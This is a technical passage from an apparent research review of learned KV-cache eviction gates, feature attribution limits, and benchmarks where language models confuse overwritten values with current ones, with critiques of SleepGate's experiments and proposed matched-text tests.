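In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved the result that Arora and colleagues cite against complete and linear methods. A method is linear if, for a function that adds up a separate term for each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own term. Integrated gradients is complete and linear, and so is SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

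A function of one input illustrates the problem. With a reference of 0 and an input of 2, consider

$$f(x) = \tfrac{x}{2}, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & x \le 1 \\ 3 - x & x > 1 \end{cases}$$

Both functions rise from 0 to 1 between the reference and the input, so a complete method must assign both an attribution of 1. But increasing the input slightly from 2 raises $f$ and lowers $g$. The attribution measures the total change from the reference to the input, so it cannot show how each function responds to small changes near the input.

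Bilodeau and colleagues treat the problem as a hypothesis test. A user sees only the attribution and must decide, for example, whether the output rises or falls as one input increases. If the model could be any function in a moderately rich class, such as one that includes ordinary neural networks, no decision rule is guaranteed to beat random guessing. A positive attribution therefore does not imply that increasing the input would raise the output, and a zero attribution does not imply that the input has no effect. They cite a clinical-trial study in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival.

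The paper's best remedy is to define the question precisely and evaluate the model many times. This is easy for a memory gate. To find out whether an entry would have survived without its flag, an experimenter can clear the flag and rank the entries again. The theorem still allows an attribution to correctly divide the score difference between two particular entries among their input features, but it limits what a reader can infer from that division about other changes.

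*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) responds that the theorem is unsurprising, because a simple attribution cannot describe a highly nonlinear model. This criticism is only partly fair, since $g$ above has just two straight pieces, and Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a weaker result for very simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* proves a more pessimistic impossibility result, that a standard attribution can fail on extremely simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs. It proposes attributing to groups of features instead. Grouping suits SleepGate, where one group could contain the key, the signature and the flag. It would avoid dividing credit among inputs that largely repeat one another, but it would not show whether the gate relied on the flag or detected the replacement in another way.

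### Retraining the IndexMem++ gate

The most detailed retraining comparisons for a gate that reads hidden states come from Gu and colleagues' pilot with Qwen3-0.6B. They trained each version for 100 steps and scored it on RULER at 8K tokens with a quarter of the cache. The standard gate, a two-layer network, scored 67.60, while a linear gate scored 53.53. Both gates read the same hidden state, so the linear gate did not lack information. It may have been unable to combine the information in the right way, or it may have needed more training.

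The pilot's three other gates each add a branch to the standard gate that gives it explicit access to history. One branch applies a learned filter to the previous eight tokens, another keeps a running summary of all previous tokens, and the last uses attention over the text so far. Each branch starts with zero weight, so training begins from the standard gate. All three gates scored within 1.2 points of the standard gate. Two runs of the standard gate with different random seeds differed by 0.28, but two runs are too few to estimate the noise well.

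Even the largest change, a gain of 1.16 points with the running summary, may not be meaningful. RULER averages 13 tasks, so a 15-point gain on a single task would produce it. In the pilot, scores on one task ranged from 0 to 47.83 across versions, and every version scored below 1 on another. The comparison is too imprecise to show whether a running summary helps.

The inference that the hidden state already contains the necessary history is plausible, because attention in the lower layers has brought earlier text into it. However, the pilot only added history and never removed it. The missing comparison is a gate trained on the token's embedding alone, which contains no context. If this gate performed as well as the standard one, history would be unnecessary for this task. If it performed much worse, the context in the hidden state would matter, and the small effect of the extra branches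 would be stronger evidence that the hidden state already contains enough history.

None of this bears on supersession directly, because all three branches read only earlier tokens.

The pilot's version without decay is in effect a gate retrained without age, and it did slightly better than the standard gate. Gu and colleagues report that decay made almost no difference when every head had the same budget. Age was therefore unnecessary on RULER, where an old fact is usually as valid as a new one. This may not hold for tasks with overwritten values, where age helps identify the outdated ones.

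### Attention weights as a measure of importance

Retraining can also show which inputs predict an entry's importance, but this requires a measure of importance. Later attention is an obvious candidate. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* gives the exact effect of deleting entry $i$ on the attention output, apart from a small constant for numerical stability:

$$o_t^{(-i)} - o_t = \frac{a_{ti}}{1-a_{ti}}\,(o_t - v_i)$$

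The effect of removing an entry depends on its attention weight and on how far its value is from the current output. Removing an entry with a weight of 0.2 and a distance of 1 shifts the output by 0.25. Removing one with a weight of only 0.05 but a distance of 10 shifts it by 0.53, so the entry with the largest weight is not always the most important.

In practice, when the query is known, attention weights are nearly enough to choose which entries to keep. Shi and Gu (2026), in *Trust the Mass*, sampled 220,656 rows of attention weights from eight models and searched for the best set of 4, 8, 16 or 32 entries to keep. The best set they found had a median of only 2 to 5% less error than keeping the entries with the largest weights. Keeping the largest weights minimizes the share of attention that is lost, and the error cannot exceed $2D$ times that share, where $D$ is the largest distance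 between any value and the full output.

An eviction rule, however, has to choose before it sees future queries. At a budget of eight entries, rules such as SnapKV and H2O had a median error 1.4 to 2.0 times that of the best set. Keeping the entries with the largest future weights gave a ratio of 1.02 to 1.03 on three of the four models in this comparison. In a retrieval test with Llama-3.1-8B, evicting entries before the question arrived lowered accuracy by 87.6 points compared with evicting them afterwards. Shi and Gu measured the 2 to 5% at single heads, and they caution that a smaller error there does not guarantee better predictions by the whole model. Still, their results explain why recent attention failed to identify damaging deletions in *AvoKV-E*. Future weights are a good guide to importance, but past weights do not reliably predict them.

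A gate might obtain some of this information from the key alone. *A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) starts from the identity

$$\log a_{ti} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log a_{tj} = \frac{q_t \cdot (k_i - \bar{k})}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $n$ is the number of cached entries and $\bar{k}$ is their average key. For one query, the ranking of entries by attention is exactly a ranking of their keys along one direction. The paper finds that one direction also approximates importance over several future queries well, and that after a preprocessing step this direction carries over to other texts. A simple linear gate could use such a direction. But the key of `x=1` does not change when `x=3` arrives, so its position along a fixed direction cannot change either.

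### Signals from recurrent layers

Li, Lou and Li (2026), in *GATESIGHT*, tested a different source of inputs. Some recent models are hybrids, which replace most attention layers with recurrent layers that have a fixed-size memory. Qwen3.8-27B has 48 recurrent layers and 16 attention layers. Each head of a recurrent layer stores its memory in a matrix $S_t$ and updates it at every token:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - b_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + b_t k_t v_t^\top$$

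Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the layer has its own keys and values, with keys of length 1. The factor $\alpha_t$ fades the whole memory. The write strength $b_t$ controls how much of the content stored under the key $k_t$ the layer erases and how strongly it writes the new value $v_t$. GateSight's gate takes as input $b_t$, $\log \alpha_t$ and the length of $v_t$ for all 48 heads in each of up to six preceding recurrent layers, for at most 864 numbers.

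Li and colleagues compared how well different predictors estimate the effect of deleting an entry from an attention layer's cache. To measure that effect, they had the model generate four continuations of each text, each up to 128 tokens long, and recorded the largest shift in the layer's output that the deletion would cause. They used 2,428 documents of about 1,000 tokens from nine collections and tested each learned predictor on a collection it had not seen in training. In the table, overlap is the share of the most important tenth of entries that the predictor also placed in its top tenth.

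| Predictor | Rank correlation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | 10.0% |
| Age, older entries first | 0.07 | 19.2% |
| Small network, three age features | 0.15 | 17.9% |
| Strength of writing to slow heads | 0.23 | 18.2% |
| Linear model, recurrent signals | 0.53 | 36.4% |
| Small network, recurrent signals | 0.52 | 38.1% |

Slow heads are those whose memory typically takes at least 1,000 tokens to fade by half. Strong writing to these heads predicted importance better than strong writing averaged over all heads, which had a correlation of only 0.10 with importance. Faster fading of the existing memory also predicted importance, with a correlation of 0.11. But no single signal was enough, and even the best single head, chosen in hindsight, reached an overlap of only 22.6%.

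The combined signals contain information that age does not. They also did better than the signals used by two hand-written rules, KeyDiff and TriAttention. On 240 of the documents, networks of the same width reached an overlap of 18.1% with KeyDiff's signal as input, 28.8% with TriAttention's and 38.2% with the recurrent signals. Li and colleagues did not remove the three kinds of signal from the network's input one at a time, so these comparisons do not show which of them the trained network relies on.

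With 10% of the cache, GateSight correctly answered 54.4% of the questions in a reading-comprehension test, compared with 18.5% for KVzap, whose gate reads hidden states. This gap does not show that the recurrent signals contain more than the hidden state. KVzap also had a different training target and divided the budget among layers differently, so the inputs may not explain the gap.

The choice of target can matter as much as the choice of inputs. Li and colleagues trained the same network on the same signals to predict which entries the model reads when it reproduces the text word for word. On a smaller set of tasks, with 40% of the cache, accuracy on mixed code and key lookup rose from 33.8% to 57.5%, but accuracy on looking up random identifiers fell from 21.2% to 2.0%. A second set of training documents gave the same pattern. An input that appears useless may be useless only for the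 target in that experiment.

Li and colleagues also used Shapley values to check their target, with cache entries as the inputs rather than the signals a gate reads. On 12 short documents, they estimated each entry's average contribution to the attention output as other entries were added and removed. These values had a rank correlation of 0.950 with the average effect of deleting only that entry and 0.948 with the average attention it received from the continuation. This agrees with Shi and Gu's finding that attention is a good measure of importance once the later queries are known.

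Moschella, Manduchi and Sener (2026), in *Learning to Evict from Key-Value Cache*, trained a gate called KVP to predict this later attention from an entry's key, value and position. The main ablations vary the training objective but not the inputs, so they do not test whether the gate needs all three. Testing this would take fairly little compute, because KVP trains on stored data without running the language model and finishes in less than 30 minutes on eight H100 accelerators.

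Such an experiment would still not test for supersession. If a model keeps attending to `x=1` after it has read `x=3`, KVP's training rewards the gate for keeping the old value. The old value also counts as important under GateSight's target if deleting it would change the output, even when the change would correct an error. In these comparisons, a gate could therefore score lower with an input that helps it identify outdated values and higher with one that predicts the model's mistakes.

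## Tests in which old values are overwritten

A gate can do well on most of the benchmarks described so far without recognizing outdated values, because their texts seldom replace one value with another. In proactive-interference tests, the text repeatedly updates the same item's value, and the model must then give the latest one. The text contains all the earlier values as well.

### How models perform without a gate

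Wang and Sun (2025) adapted such a test from the psychology of memory in *Unable to Forget*. Their texts assign values to 46 keys, which are category names such as "visual art" and "landform". Each key receives 3 to 400 values, shuffled among those of the other keys, and the model has to report the latest value of every key. In a small example, the value of "visual art" changes from "Braque" to "Pollock", then to "Basquiat" and finally to "seascape", so only "seascape" is correct.

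Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of values, so going from 10 to 100 values lowered accuracy about as much as going from 3 to 30. With 400 values per key, all but one of the medium-sized models scored close to zero, while the largest models kept fairly high accuracy. Telling the models to ignore earlier values helped little. When the updates came in strict sequence instead of shuffled order, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold, which differed between models, and then collapsed.

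More updates also make the text longer. To control for length, Wang and Sun fixed the stream and varied how many of the 46 keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two keys and scored below 5% with all 46, so length alone can't explain the errors. But the number of overwritten values was also fixed, so this control doesn't isolate the effect of overwriting.

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models identical streams and asked for either the first or the latest value of each category. As the number of values per category rose from 3 to 300, average accuracy fell from 94% to 25% on first values and from 94% to 3% on latest values. All 39 models did better on first values overall, and text length cannot explain this gap because the texts were the same. Of 9,753 errors on latest values, 56.1% were earlier values of the right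 category, 42.5% were missing answers, and 0.7% were values from other categories.

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares texts of equal length with and without overwrites, reassigning one variable repeatedly and using unrelated lines to control the length. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect without overwrites and became less accurate as the number of old values grew. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of the variable in question. GPT-4o and several models with about 70 billion parameters handled more updates. They still made errors with 64 old values, but made none on texts of the same length without overwrites. This is the clearest evidence that the overwrites themselves cause errors.

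Newer models handle simple streams much better. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of 36 texts even when it could reason briefly, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Newer models still fail on more complex records. Guo and colleagues wrote warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 dependent operations on 16 slots and asked what a slot currently held. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18 of 40. Both were right in all 40 when given the final state. The logs also require following long chains of moves, so interference is probably only part of the difficulty.

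Xie explains the decline by assuming that attention spreads evenly over all $n$ values of an item, which gives the current value a probability of $1/n$. Accuracy would then be 33% with three values and 0.3% with 300. Chattaraj and Raj measured 94% and 3%, so models clearly favor the current value when there are few old ones but lose this advantage as old values accumulate.

The studies disagree about which old values models wrongly return. Wang and Sun found that, when there were few updates, these were mostly values from just before the latest one. Guo and colleagues also found that the most recent old value came up more often than chance. Chattaraj and Raj found mostly values from early in the stream. Evicting the oldest entries helps only if the oldest values cause the errors.

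### Selective Attention on variable assignment

Leviathan and colleagues tested whether a transformer learns to suppress old values when its attention mechanism makes this easy. They trained two small three-layer models, one with Selective Attention and one with standard attention. Each text contained 128 assignments to three variables, with 1,000 possible values. The Selective Attention model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 1,000 training steps, at which point the standard model was at 26%. Both models had reached 100% by the end of training at step 65,536.

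The two models had nevertheless learned different solutions. On texts with the same three variables but only two possible values, the Selective Attention model still scored 100%, while the standard model fell to 70%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two values. The standard model's loss was 3.64, far above the 0.69 of an even guess, so many of its wrong answers must have been very confident. It may have relied on the fact that most values in a training text occur only once.

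In the Selective Attention model, each assignment to a variable masks the earlier assignments to that variable. The separate terms of the mask show which later tokens suppressed an entry, so attribution doesn't require gradients or a reference input.

The mask probably responds to a repeated variable name rather than a changed value. In this task, any later assignment to `x` makes the earlier one unnecessary, even if the value is the same, so training does not reward the model for comparing the two values.

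### SleepGate's training and results

Xie's experiment simplifies Wang and Sun's test. Each text assigns up to 30 values from a set of 500 to a single entity, and the model then has to give the latest one. The transformer has four layers and 793,344 parameters, and SleepGate's modules add 123,969.

Training takes 45 epochs, or passes through the training data. For the first 10, the transformer learns to predict the next token with the gate switched off. For the next 5, only the gate trains. It learns from correct labels that mark which entries are superseded, and it reaches 99.3% accuracy on them. For the last 30, all parts train together while the longest streams grow from 5 values to 30.

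The loss in this final stage has four parts. An ordinary next-token loss applies to predictions made without the gate's attention bias, and a retrieval loss rewards the correct answer when the bias is on. A compression loss penalizes high average retention scores. An alignment loss penalizes disagreement between each entry's retention score $r_i$ and its supersession flag $u_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[(1-u_i)\log r_i + u_i \log(1-r_i)\big]$$

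Here $n$ is the number of entries. The loss is lowest when current entries score 1 and flagged entries score 0.

Xie tested each system on 200 texts per stream length. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the current value or an old one.

| Values in the text | SleepGate, current | SleepGate, old | Full cache, current | Full cache, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
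| 2 | 99.0 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 21.0 |
| 10 | 97.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 17.0 |
| 15 | 73.5 | 23.5 | 3.0 | 20.0 |
| 20 | 30.5 | 55.5 | 1.5 | 18.5 |
| 30 | 16.5 | 62.0 | 2.5 | 19.5 |

With ten values, SleepGate's two figures add up to more than 100%, probably because a value can occur twice in a stream and a correct answer can then also match an old value. None of the five baselines, which included a sliding window and H2O, scored above 18% at any length.

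### Why the baselines are a poor comparison

The full-cache baseline's main problem is that it rarely copies a value from the text, even when there is no other value to interfere. With one value in the text, it gave that value in only 8.0% of cases. With two values, 83.5% of its answers matched neither. When it did return a value from the text, its choice looked random. With ten values, for example, 19.0% of its answers came from the text and 2.0% were correct, so it chose the right value about one time in ten, which is close to chance.

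SleepGate scored 82.5% with only one value, so most of its lead exists even when there are no old values to suppress. Xie attributes this score to the transformer's own retrieval ability, but the baseline uses the same transformer and reaches only 8.0%. The difference in training loss is a more likely explanation. SleepGate's retrieval loss focuses on the answer, while the baselines train on ordinary next-token prediction, and many of the tokens in these texts are random values that no model can predict.

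The decay-only system from the previous section scored only 9.5% with one value, so its 7.0% with five values is weaker evidence for the learned gate than it appears.

SleepGate's score rises from 82.5% with one value to 99.0% with two, and Xie takes this as confirmation that the bias improves retrieval when values conflict. However, according to the paper, the interference streams used for training had 2 to 50 values, so the lower score with one value may simply reflect little training on single-value texts.

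A fairer comparison would keep SleepGate's trained weights and switch off the bias. The final training stage computes predictions with and without the bias, but Xie reports test results only with it on. If accuracy with five values stayed near 99.5% without the bias, the gate would have contributed little to the answers, whatever scores it gave.

### What attribution could learn from this gate

Suppose the gate does suppress the old values. The texts still cannot show which input it relies on, because each text has one entity and every entry except the newest is superseded. "Superseded" and "not the most recent" therefore mean the same thing. Let $m_i$ be 0 for the newest entry and 1 for all others, and consider gates of the form

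$$r_i = 1 - w\,u_i - (1-w)\,m_i, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1$$

In Xie's texts, $u_i = m_i$ if the flag works correctly, so every value of $w$ gives the same scores. With two variables, the scores depend on $w$. In `y=7; x=1; x=3`, the entry for `y=7` is still current but no longer the newest, so its score is $w$, and the gate keeps it if $w = 1$ and suppresses it if $w = 0$.

Attribution could estimate $w$ for a particular trained gate and so predict how it would treat `y=7`. That would be useful, although another training run might produce a different $w$ and the same test results. A high $w$ would mainly confirm that the alignment loss worked, since the flag is also one of the gate's inputs. The gate's parameter count implies that it takes 578 numbers as input, which fits four vectors of 128 numbers, a signature of 64, the attention total and the flag. The gate could reduce the alignment loss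 almost to zero by copying the flag and ignoring the other 577.

The 99.3% accuracy on supersession labels should also be compared with a baseline. If the streams in that stage were spread evenly between 2 and 30 values, a gate that labeled every entry superseded would be 94% accurate. Xie concludes that conflict detection is relatively easy for the learned signatures, but each text has only one entity, so the test never requires them to distinguish between two items.

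These texts also can't show whether the gate has learned which kinds of value tend to go out of date, because the values are arbitrary tokens whose content doesn't predict whether they will be replaced.

### Why SleepGate fails on long streams

Xie attributes the collapse beyond ten values partly to leakage. A superseded entry with a score of 0.01 keeps a little attention, and the paper suggests that 29 such entries together can overwhelm the current one. The formula for the bias makes it possible to check this. Let $r_c$ and $\ell_c$ be the current entry's score and attention logit, and let $r_j$ and $\ell_j$ be those of an old entry. The total attention to old entries, relative to the current one, is

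$$\frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{current}}} = \sum_{j} \left(\frac{r_j}{r_c}\right)^{5} e^{\ell_j - \ell_c}$$

If the current entry scores 1 and the logits are equal, an old entry with a score of 0.01 has a bias of −23 and receives $0.01^5 = 10^{-10}$ times the current entry's attention weight. All 29 old entries together receive about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ times that weight. To match the current entry, their logits would have to be about 20 higher. Leakage from well-suppressed entries therefore cannot plausibly explain why 62.0% of answers were old values.

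With equal logits, 29 old entries together receive as much attention as the current one only if their scores are about 0.51, since $29 \times 0.51^5 \approx 1$. A gate that gives such scores has not suppressed the old entries properly. A gate might also score the current entry too low. Gu and colleagues showed that the softmax cancels any bias that all entries share, so if all 30 entries scored 0.01, the gate would have no effect, and with equal logits the old entries would receive 29/30 of the attention.

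Xie also argues that a signature of 64 numbers is too small to distinguish 30 updates of the same entity. But similar signatures set the flag, so 30 identical ones would correctly mark the 29 old entries. Making them more distinct could leave some old entries unmarked. Signature size would matter for telling different entities apart, which this experiment does not test.

Limited training on long streams is another possible cause. The maximum stream length reaches 30 only in the final epoch, and accuracy is lowest for the lengths added last. The retention scores on long streams would be the most direct evidence, but Xie does not report them.

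Strengthening the bias, which Xie proposes as a remedy, would also help to locate the fault. Suppose the old entries score 0.6 and the current entry 0.9. With equal logits, the ratio above is $29 \times (2/3)^5 \approx 3.8$, so old values receive most of the attention. Raising the exponent from 5 to 20 would reduce the ratio to about 0.009. If a stronger bias restored accuracy without retraining, the gate would be ranking the entries correctly but with too small a margin. If accuracy stayed low, the ranking itself would probably be wrong.

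Applying attribution to these failures could be more informative than applying it to the successes. If an old entry received a high score despite a correct flag, some other input must have raised the score, and attribution could identify that input. If the flag was wrong, the error would come from the comparison of signatures.

### A test that separates the explanations

A better test would interleave several entities, so that an older value is not always an outdated one. In a long shuffled stream with 46 keys, a gate that kept only the latest 100 assignments would lose about five of the 46 current values and keep about 59 outdated ones. Xie describes multi-entity training texts and lists multi-entity tests as future work, but the reported experiment includes neither.

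Matched texts can then isolate the response to an overwrite. The pair used earlier, `y=7; x=1; x=3` and `y=7; x=1; y=3`, is enough for a simple measure. Let $s_y$ and $s_x$ be the scores of `y=7` and `x=1`, and compare the difference between them in the two texts:

$$\Delta = (s_y - s_x)_{\text{ending in } x=3} - (s_y - s_x)_{\text{ending in } y=3}$$

Each entry has the same age and the same preceding text in both cases, so any fixed preference for one of them cancels. $\Delta$ is therefore exactly zero for a creation-time gate and for the bias of the Forgetting Transformer. The example gate from the introduction, with a score of 1 − 0.1 × age − 0.6 × flag, gives differences of 0.5 and −0.7, so $\Delta = 1.2$. This is twice the weight of the flag, because the age term cancels.

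Guo and colleagues built longer pairs on the same principle. They took 120 texts on which a model had answered wrongly and renamed the variable in the earlier assignments. All the values stayed in place, but the earlier ones were no longer assigned to the variable in the question. The same texts could be used to test a gate.

A positive $\Delta$ could mean that a gate detects a changed value or only that it detects a repeated name, because the overwritten variable is also the one whose name appears again. Texts that mention a variable without assigning it a new value can separate these explanations, as can texts that repeat an old value after the current one. The table shows what three rules would evict, assuming that SleepGate's signatures identify the variable correctly.

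| Text | Entries to evict | By age | By SleepGate's flag | By supersession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `y=7; x=1; x=3` | 1 | `y=7` | `x=1` | `x=1` |
| `y=7; x=1; y=3` | 1 | `y=7` | `y=7` | `y=7` |
| `y=7; x=1; print x` | 1 | `y=7` | `x=1` | no outdated value |
| `x=1; y=7; x=3; x was 1` | 2 | `x=1`, `y=7` | `x=1`, `x=3` | `x=1`, `x was 1` |

Each rule gives a different result in the bottom row. SleepGate's flag would mark the current value `x=3` as superseded because a later entry is also about `x`. It would leave `x was 1` unflagged because no later entry is about `x`. A gate that follows the flag would therefore delete `x=3`, the correct answer, and keep `x was 1`, which repeats the old value.

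Repeating an old value late in the input also causes errors in models without a gate. In dialogues about changing preferences, Guo and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B for the current preference. When the old preference came up again near the question, 75.5% to 94.5% of answers were old values, depending on the other preferences mentioned. Some of these mentions could have signaled a renewed preference, and clearly marking them as history lowered the rate to 25.5%. Position also mattered. In a follow-up with identical messages, moving a historical mention closer to the question raised the rate from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no old values with the mention in either position.

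For each text, researchers would need the scores, the evictions and the model's answer, with the gate on and off. The model should first be able to answer questions about texts without overwrites, which Xie's baselines could not do. It should also answer in its own words instead of choosing from options. On another benchmark of changing preferences, Guo and colleagues found that old preferences made up 82.1% of Qwen2.5-7B's free-form errors and 29.4% of its multiple-choice errors, although overall accuracy was nearly the same in both formats.

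Age no longer determines the flag in these texts, so researchers could also swap inputs, as in the previous section, with less risk of creating unrealistic entries.

### Suggested and established changes

*Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates* (Chen and Le, 2026) studies how gates respond to remarks that suggest a change without establishing it. These gates delete stored statements about a user, not entries in a key-value cache. Suppose a user has said "I drive a blue sedan". That statement becomes outdated if they later say they sold the sedan and now drive a hatchback, but not if they say they test-drove a hatchback.

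Chen and Le relabeled 500 pairs of statements and tested several gates, including Jev, a commercial model that returns a score or a choice among options. Using a score and a fixed threshold, Jev deleted 93.1% of statements when a change was established, but also 39.2% when a change was only suggested. Giving Jev three options, a more precise prompt and the user's original words reduced these rates to 77.8% and 15.5%.

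The prompt and the extra input accounted for the improvement. When Chen and Le kept both and asked for a yes-or-no answer, Jev deleted 18.6% of the statements with a suggested change, compared with 17.5% in a repeat with three options. This lower rate is uncertain because it is based mostly on labels from other language models. On the 25 suggested changes labeled by a person, Jev deleted 48.0% of the statements when given three options.

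SleepGate's flag is likely to make the same mistake, because it responds to any later entry that seems to concern the same item. Training labels could reinforce the error. Of 179 pairs that the original benchmark counted as changes, only 72 met Chen and Le's stricter definition. A gate trained on the original labels would learn to delete a statement when a later entry only hints at a change, and its scores would still agree well with those labels. Adding lines such as `x may become 3` to the matched texts would reveal this error, because `x=1` should then stay in the cache.

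## Probes and interventions in models without a gate

A gate that reads hidden states can detect an outdated value only if the transformer has already computed a signal that the value is outdated, in a hidden state the gate reads. In `x=1; x=3; x=?`, the entry for the 1 cannot hold such a signal, because the model wrote it before the update. The tokens of `x=3` and of the question could hold one, since they come after the old value. If the signal appears only at the question, a gate that evicts entries before the question arrives cannot use it. Researchers have looked for such signals in ordinary transformers with probing and activation patching.

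### Probes and activation patching

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a given piece of information from hidden states, while the transformer itself stays fixed. A linear probe gives each candidate value $v$ the probability

$$q(v \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)_v$$

where $h$ is a hidden state and $W$ and $b$ are learned. A hidden state has thousands of coordinates, so a probe can find patterns that mean nothing. The shuffled-label control therefore repeats the whole procedure with the labels reassigned to texts at random. This keeps the hidden states and the label frequencies but breaks the link between them, and a real signal should score far above the shuffled version.

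The control does not show that the model uses the information. Suppose one coordinate records how recently the text assigned each value, and another records how often the text mentioned it. A probe can find the current value by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, even if the model adds them and returns an old value that the text mentions often.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an internal activation. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) call this procedure an interchange intervention in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* They run the model on a text and on a counterfactual version that differs in one controlled way, copy an activation from the counterfactual run into the original run, and check whether the output changes. In a program such as `b=8; q=b; z=q`, for example, the counterfactual replaces the 8 with another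 number. If copying one activation makes the model answer with the new number, that activation carried the value.

Let $g$ be the current value's score minus the old value's score. For a failed run and a successful counterpart, the share of the gap that a patch recovers is

$$R = 100\,\frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{failed}}}{g_{\text{successful}} - g_{\text{failed}}}$$

If $g$ is −2 in the failed run, 3 in the successful run and 1 after patching, then $R$ is 60%. A negative $R$ means the patch moved the model further toward the old value.

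### Readable current values behind wrong answers

Guo and colleagues probed two models on 1,200 dialogues in which a user revises preferences about meals, music and learning. The probe read the final-layer hidden state at the position where the answer begins and chose among 21 values. When the models wrongly answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current value a mean probability of 84.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. With shuffled labels, the figure was between 3.2% and 6.4%, close to the 4.8% expected from guessing.

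The probe's probabilities sum to one, so on these errors the old values together received at most 15.2% and 17.8% on average. The probe therefore distinguished the current value from the old ones rather than just detecting which values the dialogue contained. The signal was about seven percentage points weaker on failures after an adjustment for length. However, the probe read the signal after the question, and it predicted a value without labeling any cache entries.

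If the current value is available, something must favor the old one. Guo and colleagues measured the share of attention that goes to old assignments at the answer position:

$$\rho_{\text{old}} = \frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{old}} + A_{\text{current}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{current}}$ are the total attention on old and current assignments. In Qwen, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher on old-value errors than on correct answers. In Llama, it was only 1.2 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.8, so this measure does not explain Llama's errors. In a separate comparison, a conflicting update shifted five models' attention towards the old value, relative to equally long texts without one, even when the models answered correctly.

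Patching located Qwen's failure in the late layers. Replacing hidden states there recovered 78.1% of the score gap on average, while replacing them in early and middle layers recovered nothing. Part of this difference is expected because late hidden states are close to the output.

Guo and colleagues searched the small model Pythia-160M for individual heads that promoted old values on one set of examples, then removed those heads on another set. This corrected 38.4% of old-value errors. Removing random sets of heads from the same layers corrected 8.7% on average, but the 95% range reached 29.9%. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar head in Gemma-2-2B. Removing it widened the correct value's lead over a competing value, while removing another head narrowed the lead.

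Two of the Pythia heads attended less to the current value when the model wrongly answered with an old one. One head gave the current value 57% of its attention on correct answers but only 8% on these errors. The content it would have passed on from the current assignment favored the right answer about equally in both cases, so the stored value was intact but the head did not select it. The other head showed a milder version of the same change.

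### How old values add up

Guo and colleagues explain this kind of failure with a one-layer model that copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight. Let $s_c$ be the attention score of the current value and $s_1, \dots, s_k$ the scores of $k$ old values. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{current})}{P(\text{any old value})} = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j}}$$

Each additional old value adds a positive term to the denominator, so the ratio falls even if the current value's score never changes. If every old score is lower than the current one by a margin $\Delta$, the probability of copying the current value is

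$$P(\text{current}) = \frac{1}{1 + k e^{-\Delta}}$$

With a margin of 2, this is 88% for one old value, 48% for eight and 10% for 64. Reaching 90% with 64 old values would require a margin of about 6.4. The current value has the highest score in every case, but eight or 64 old values together outweigh it. Assignments to other variables do not affect the ratio.

This also means a gate does not need to find every old value. In the example with 64 old values, evicting 48 of them would raise the probability from 10% to 32%, as long as the current value stays in the cache.

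A more recent value does not always get a higher score. Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. For keys with the same content, the score is a sum of cosines of the distance to the query. Guo and colleagues give an example with a single cosine that repeats every ten tokens. At distances of one and five tokens, the current value scores 0.81 and the old value −1, which makes the current value about six times as likely. Adding five tokens before the question changes the scores to −0.81 and 1, which makes the old value about six times as likely. A real head combines many frequencies and can learn to favor recent text, so the example shows only that the encoding alone does not ensure a preference for recent text. The measurements in Pythia do not isolate the effect of position.

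### Redirecting attention

Guo and colleagues tested the attention account directly by correcting the attention and checking whether the answer changed. At the last position of the prompt, they added a bias $\beta$ to the attention scores of tokens that state the current value and subtracted it from the scores of tokens that state old values. This multiplies the ratio of current to old attention by $e^{2\beta}$ in each adjusted head. With a bias of 1, a head that splits its attention 40 to 60 between current and old values would split it about 83 to 17.

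A program identified the current value from the known wording of the dialogues. For comparison, Guo and colleagues gave the models this value as a written reminder before the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The bias adapted to each input in the first five models and was fixed in advance in the last two.

| Model | Unchanged | Redirected attention | Written reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
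| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5 | 95.2 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.7 | 93.1 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 88.6 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1 | 91.9 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed bias | 37.6 | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fixed bias | 40.5 | 41.7 | 98.5 |

The adaptive bias corrected between 84% and 95% of old-value errors and preserved at least 98% of already correct answers. Applying the bias to random heads or positions did not produce such gains, and reversing it lowered accuracy. The fixed bias corrected only 13 of 491 old-value errors in Qwen2.5-14B, so the repair depends on how the bias is calibrated.

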